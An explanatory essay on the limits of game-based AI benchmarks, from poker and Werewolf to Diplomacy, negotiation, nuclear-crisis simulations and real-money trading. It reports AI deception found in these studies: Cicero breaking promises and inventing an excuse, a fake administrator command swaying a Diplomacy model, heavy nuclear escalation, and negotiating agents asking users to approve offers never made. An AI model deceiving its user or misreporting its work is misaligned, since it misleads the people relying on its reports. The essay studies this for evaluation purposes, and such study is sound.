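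Looking for a Nash equilibrium doesn't settle the matter, because there are two in which each side makes a definite choice. If both negotiate, neither gains by staying away, and if both stay away, neither gains by turning up alone. The buyer's best choice depends on the probability *q* that the owner will come. Negotiating earns

15*q* − 5(1 − *q*) = 20*q* − 5,

which is above zero if *q* is more than one quarter.

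Talking can therefore help both sides. An owner who plans to come wants the buyer to know it, and an owner who plans to stay away gains nothing by lying. In two-player poker, a player has no reason to trust anything the opponent says, because information that helps one player hurts the other.

The two sides still disagree about the price. Any price between $65 and $95 leaves both with a profit after their costs, but if the buyer refuses to pay more than $70 and the owner insists on $90, they make no deal and each loses $5. A tester who ranks agents only by their own profit may reward stubbornness, except when two stubborn agents meet.

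### Talk and teams in Werewolf

Google's Game Arena adds conversation and teams through Werewolf, a game in which eight players receive secret roles. The two werewolves know each other and choose a victim every night. By day, all the survivors talk and vote on whom to expel. The other six players win if they expel both werewolves. One of the six, the seer, learns one player's role each night, and another, the doctor, can protect one player from attack.

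Small rule changes can affect how much deception matters in Werewolf. Under the standard rules, the seer could reveal their role at once and rely on the doctor's protection every night. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues had Gemini 3 Pro play all eight roles in 500 games, and the villagers won 73%. The villagers' win rate fell to 57% after changes to the doctor's powers, the handling of tied votes and the order of speaking.

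Eight models then played 31,472 games. Gemini 3 Pro came first and Gemini 3 Flash second, with confidence intervals that don't overlap. GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 followed, too close to rank against each other. The large number of games preserved much of poker's precision, but the test has no fixed standard like poker's because nobody can compute an equilibrium for a game of free conversation. Kaggle's equilibrium rating only compares the models with one another.

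The models rank very differently at Werewolf than at poker. Grok 4 won 27 bb/100 in Game Arena's poker contest but came seventh of eight at Werewolf, while Gemini 3 Pro lost 15 bb/100 at poker. The rank correlation between the two games is only about 0.2, compared with about 0.6 between Werewolf and chess, which has no hidden information. With only eight models, the 95% interval for the correlation between poker and Werewolf runs from about −0.6 to 0.8. Still, the results don't support the idea that hidden-information games measure one shared skill.

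In a smaller test by Foaster, GPT-5 won 96.7% of its games, according to The Decoder, which is too many to be luck. But each pair of models played only ten games per role. In an even contest, one side or the other wins at least seven of ten games about a third of the time, so a seven-to-three result between two models could be luck.

### Diplomacy

In the board game Diplomacy, seven players control European powers. They negotiate in private, then reveal their moves at the same time, and they do not have to keep their promises. Cicero, which Meta presented in 2022, combined a language model with a separate planning program. Over 40 games in an anonymous online league, it scored more than twice the average of its human opponents.

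That result doesn't show that Cicero was good at diplomacy in the ordinary sense. In *More Victories, Less Cooperation*, Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues (2024) ran two dozen more games with people, totaling more than 200 player-hours. Cicero consistently outplayed them, but mainly through its choice of moves, and it struggled with persuasion and deception. It still lied. *AI Deception* (2023) documents promises that Cicero never intended to keep and agreements that it broke, despite its developers' efforts to make it honest. When a player asked why it had disappeared during a ten-minute outage, it said it had been on the phone with its girlfriend. These findings are compatible because a player can lie without doing it well or needing it to win.

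Language models can now play Diplomacy without special training. In *Democratizing Diplomacy* (Duffy, Paech and colleagues, 2025), each model played France in 20 games against six copies of a small model, Devstral-Small. Larger models generally scored higher, but many confidence intervals overlapped. The 20 games cost up to $250 per model, so a sample as large as those used in poker would be very expensive.

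The prompt also had a large effect. Devstral-Small won 3 of 10 games as France with the original instructions and 9 of 10 with more aggressive ones. Chance alone would produce a difference this large only about 2% of the time.

In a separate experiment, Duffy and colleagues told a model playing Turkey to win over hostile powers, all played by Mistral-Small, a small model. Lies and apologies worked more often than appeals to reason, empathy or fairness. A fake command from an administrator changed allegiances about as often as the best of these methods, and shifted them more than twice as far. Poker can't reveal this kind of vulnerability. However, the result may apply only to Mistral-Small.

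### Negotiating against rivals

Negotiation tests can have large samples when agents talk only to one another. In *Advancing AI Negotiations* (2025), people wrote and refined prompts for language-model negotiators, which then held about 120,000 negotiations across several scenarios. Established principles of human negotiation were also relevant to the agents. The sample is comparable to the number of hands in a long poker match, but the scenarios were invented and nobody was bound by the deals. The study was also a contest between people's prompts, so its results don't rank models.

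A one-on-one test can miss problems that appear in a market. *Before AI Agents Negotiate for Us* (2026) compares nine designs of negotiating program, including one that learned only from isolated negotiations. That program completed far fewer deals when rivals competed with it for scarce customers. A version trained against rivals avoided this problem but failed because some of its inputs had different values in use than in training. Heads-up poker is also an isolated contest between two players, so a good score in it does not rule out either failure.

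Some researchers claim little for such simulations. *TradeWar* (2026), which tests agents in stylised trade negotiations, describes its own scope as "bounded" and "non-predictive".

### Simulated nuclear crises

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Kenneth Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear powers. Each pair of models met six times, and each model also played itself once, for 21 games and 329 turns in total. Each turn, both players publicly signalled an intention and privately chose an action, which could differ from the signal. The options ran from surrender to all-out nuclear war. Occasionally the simulation replaced a player's choice with a more aggressive one, and only that player knew it was an accident.

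Claude won 8 of its 12 games against other models, GPT-5.2 won 6 and Gemini won 4. At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of all games. The models never chose any of the eight options for making concessions, even when they were losing.

Payne gives most weight to the effect of deadlines. GPT-5.2 lost all four of its games without a deadline but won six of eight with a deadline, because it became much more willing to escalate. This matters for safety testing because a model that seems restrained in one setting may not be in another.

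The simulation includes reputation, private intentions and accidents, which poker either lacks or has only in a simple form. But there were only 21 games, so the 95% interval for Claude's win rate is wide, from about 39% to 86%. Luck alone would produce a difference as extreme as GPT-5.2's between games with and without deadlines about 6% of the time. Payne also acknowledges that the deadlines belonged to particular scenarios, so something else in those scenarios could have caused the change.

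The count behind the finding on nuclear weapons wasn't close, but the finding does depend on the simulation's set-up. The states were fictional, the designer set the victory conditions, and in one scenario the rising power was told that its opportunity might not come again. More games under the same rules would give a more precise estimate of the models' behaviour in this simulation, but wouldn't show how the models would advise a real government.

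### Trading with real money

Markets have real stakes and opponents that no researcher designed. In *Prediction Arena* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), six models each received $10,000 to trade on Kalshi, an exchange where people bet on future events. They made 2,916 trades in 57 days, and all six lost money. The table splits the results at 14 February, and its second column of returns is calculated from the published balances.

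| Model | Return to 14 February | Return after 14 February | Total return |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.7 | −7.2% | −9.5% | −16.0% |
| Grok 4.20 (test version) | −4.4% | −16.3% | −20.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | −11.9% | −9.8% | −20.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | −7.2% | −20.2% | −25.9% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | −25.3% | −7.0% | −30.5% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | −26.8% | −5.4% | −30.8% |

The ranking almost reversed in the second period. The two models that had lost the most in the first period lost the least in the second, and the early leader had the second-largest loss. The total doesn't show this because it includes the early losses. Luck, different markets or smaller bets by the early losers could explain the reversal, but a ranking that changes this much within two months is poor evidence of lasting skill.

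The thousands of trades aren't thousands of independent results, because many depend on the same events. The choice of exchange also mattered. On Polymarket, where they could search for their own bets, the same six models lost an average of only 1.1% in four weeks, partly because one made no trades.

An earlier contest, Alpha Arena, gave six models $10,000 each to trade cryptocurrency derivatives. ForkLog's *Four Out of Six AI Models Suffer Losses in Trading Tournament* reports final balances from $4,126 for GPT-5 to $12,231 for Qwen3 Max. The organiser, Nof1, warned in *Exploring the Limits of Large Language Models as Quant Traders* that the sample was small and early successes might be luck.

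Replaying past markets is one way to get more results. Wang (2026) did this with US shares in *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha*, showing models each headline only after its publication. Two runs of the same model that differed only in random seed ended 5.2 percentage points apart on average. That is more than the gap between first and third place in *Prediction Arena*, although the markets were different. In 91 runs of six models, Wang found no significant return beyond what exposure to the market and common investment styles would explain.

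Replay can also present every model with the same decision, much like duplicate play in poker. For *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production*, Barton, Constantakis and colleagues (2026) recorded 416 situations from trading agents in actual use and put them to several leading models. The models' decisions were statistically indistinguishable in quality. The method removes differences in market luck, but it can't show how other traders would have reacted to a different choice.

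### Where poker's algorithms have found use

Tuomas Sandholm, who helped create Libratus, founded Strategic Machine to apply the underlying methods to business and Strategy Robot to apply them to defence. Wired reported in January 2019 that Strategy Robot had won a two-year US Army contract worth up to $10 million. The contract shows that the Army was interested, but not that the methods improved its decisions.

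Game theory has been used more visibly in security. In 2007, Los Angeles International Airport began to schedule vehicle checkpoints and dog patrols with ARMOR, a program from Milind Tambe's research group at the University of Southern California. Like a poker solver, ARMOR chooses at random with calculated probabilities.

Suppose one patrol has to protect two terminals and stops any attack on the one it guards. An attack on an unguarded terminal would do 2 units of damage at A and 1 unit at B. If the patrol is at A with probability *p* and at B otherwise, the expected damage is 2(1 − *p*) from an attack on A and *p* from an attack on B. The two are equal when *p* is 2/3. Even an attacker who knows this probability can then expect to do only 2/3 of a unit of damage, whereas if the patrol always guarded A, an attack on B would do 1 unit.

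In these cases, people transfer an algorithm to a new problem. They have to specify the problem's players, actions and payoffs, and the program then computes a new strategy. The poker program's win rate doesn't indicate how good that strategy is. If the officials misjudge how much harm an attack would do, the program will produce the wrong schedule even if its calculations are exact. Attacks are also too rare for anyone to measure the schedule's win rate.

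A language model's poker score can predict its performance elsewhere only if the same model can do well at another task without anyone rebuilding it. The success of solvers in security or defence isn't evidence for that.

### Bluffing and deceiving a user

Poker players agree to a game that allows bluffing. A bluff also doesn't have to mislead the opponent about the odds. In the earlier bluffing game, for example, an opponent who knows the equilibrium strategy will correctly conclude that a bet means a flush two times in three. But a user who asks an agent whether it has tested some code relies on the answer and hasn't agreed to be fooled.

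A model that never bluffs may be bad at poker. Bluffing at the right rate is good strategy, and it isn't evidence that a model will lie to the person it works for.

A model that plays poker more aggressively doesn't necessarily lie more in negotiations. Grok 4 plays poker much more aggressively than Gemini 3 Pro, but its lie rate in the negotiation scenarios of *PieArena* (2026) was about 11%, compared with about 40% for Gemini 3 Pro. Other language models identified the lies, and people checked a sample of such judgments. Two models are too few to establish a general pattern.

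How often a model lies in one game is a poor guide even to how often it will lie in another. *When Agents Lie* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested three models in six repeated games and recorded each model's private plan, public announcement and final action in every round. When models broke their word, they had usually planned to. But the same model could be completely honest in one game and break nearly every announcement in another.

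The instructions may also permit deception. The prompt in *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (2026) states that players' messages "are not binding commitments", so a model that announces one action and takes another is still following the rules.

Kelly argues that Werewolf can serve as a safety sandbox, testing both how well models detect manipulation and how well they deceive, "without the stakes of real-world deployment". This is reasonable as a claim about ability, because no user loses money when a player lies, and the tester knows every player's role and can easily check who told the truth. If a model can't keep up a simple false story in the game, that is some evidence that it would struggle to do so elsewhere, unless it was reluctant to lie or handled the format badly.

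The game provides much less evidence about whether a model would choose to deceive someone. The rules give the werewolves a deceptive role, and the harness instructs every player to put the team's victory first, so the model's instructions require it to lie. The worry about deployed agents is that they might lie against their instructions. Training a model on Werewolf is also riskier than testing it, because rewarding wins would reward convincing lies, and the habit might carry over to other tasks.

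A better test of honesty would look at what an agent tells its own user. *SovereignNegotiation-Bench* records cases where agents ask the user to approve an amount that the other party never offered. One model did this in 27% of episodes and the others in at most 7%. Some of these cases may be mistakes, not lies. To tell the difference, a tester could give the agent a reason to hide a bad concession, then check whether its reports to the user contained more false statements and whether those statements tended to make its work look better.
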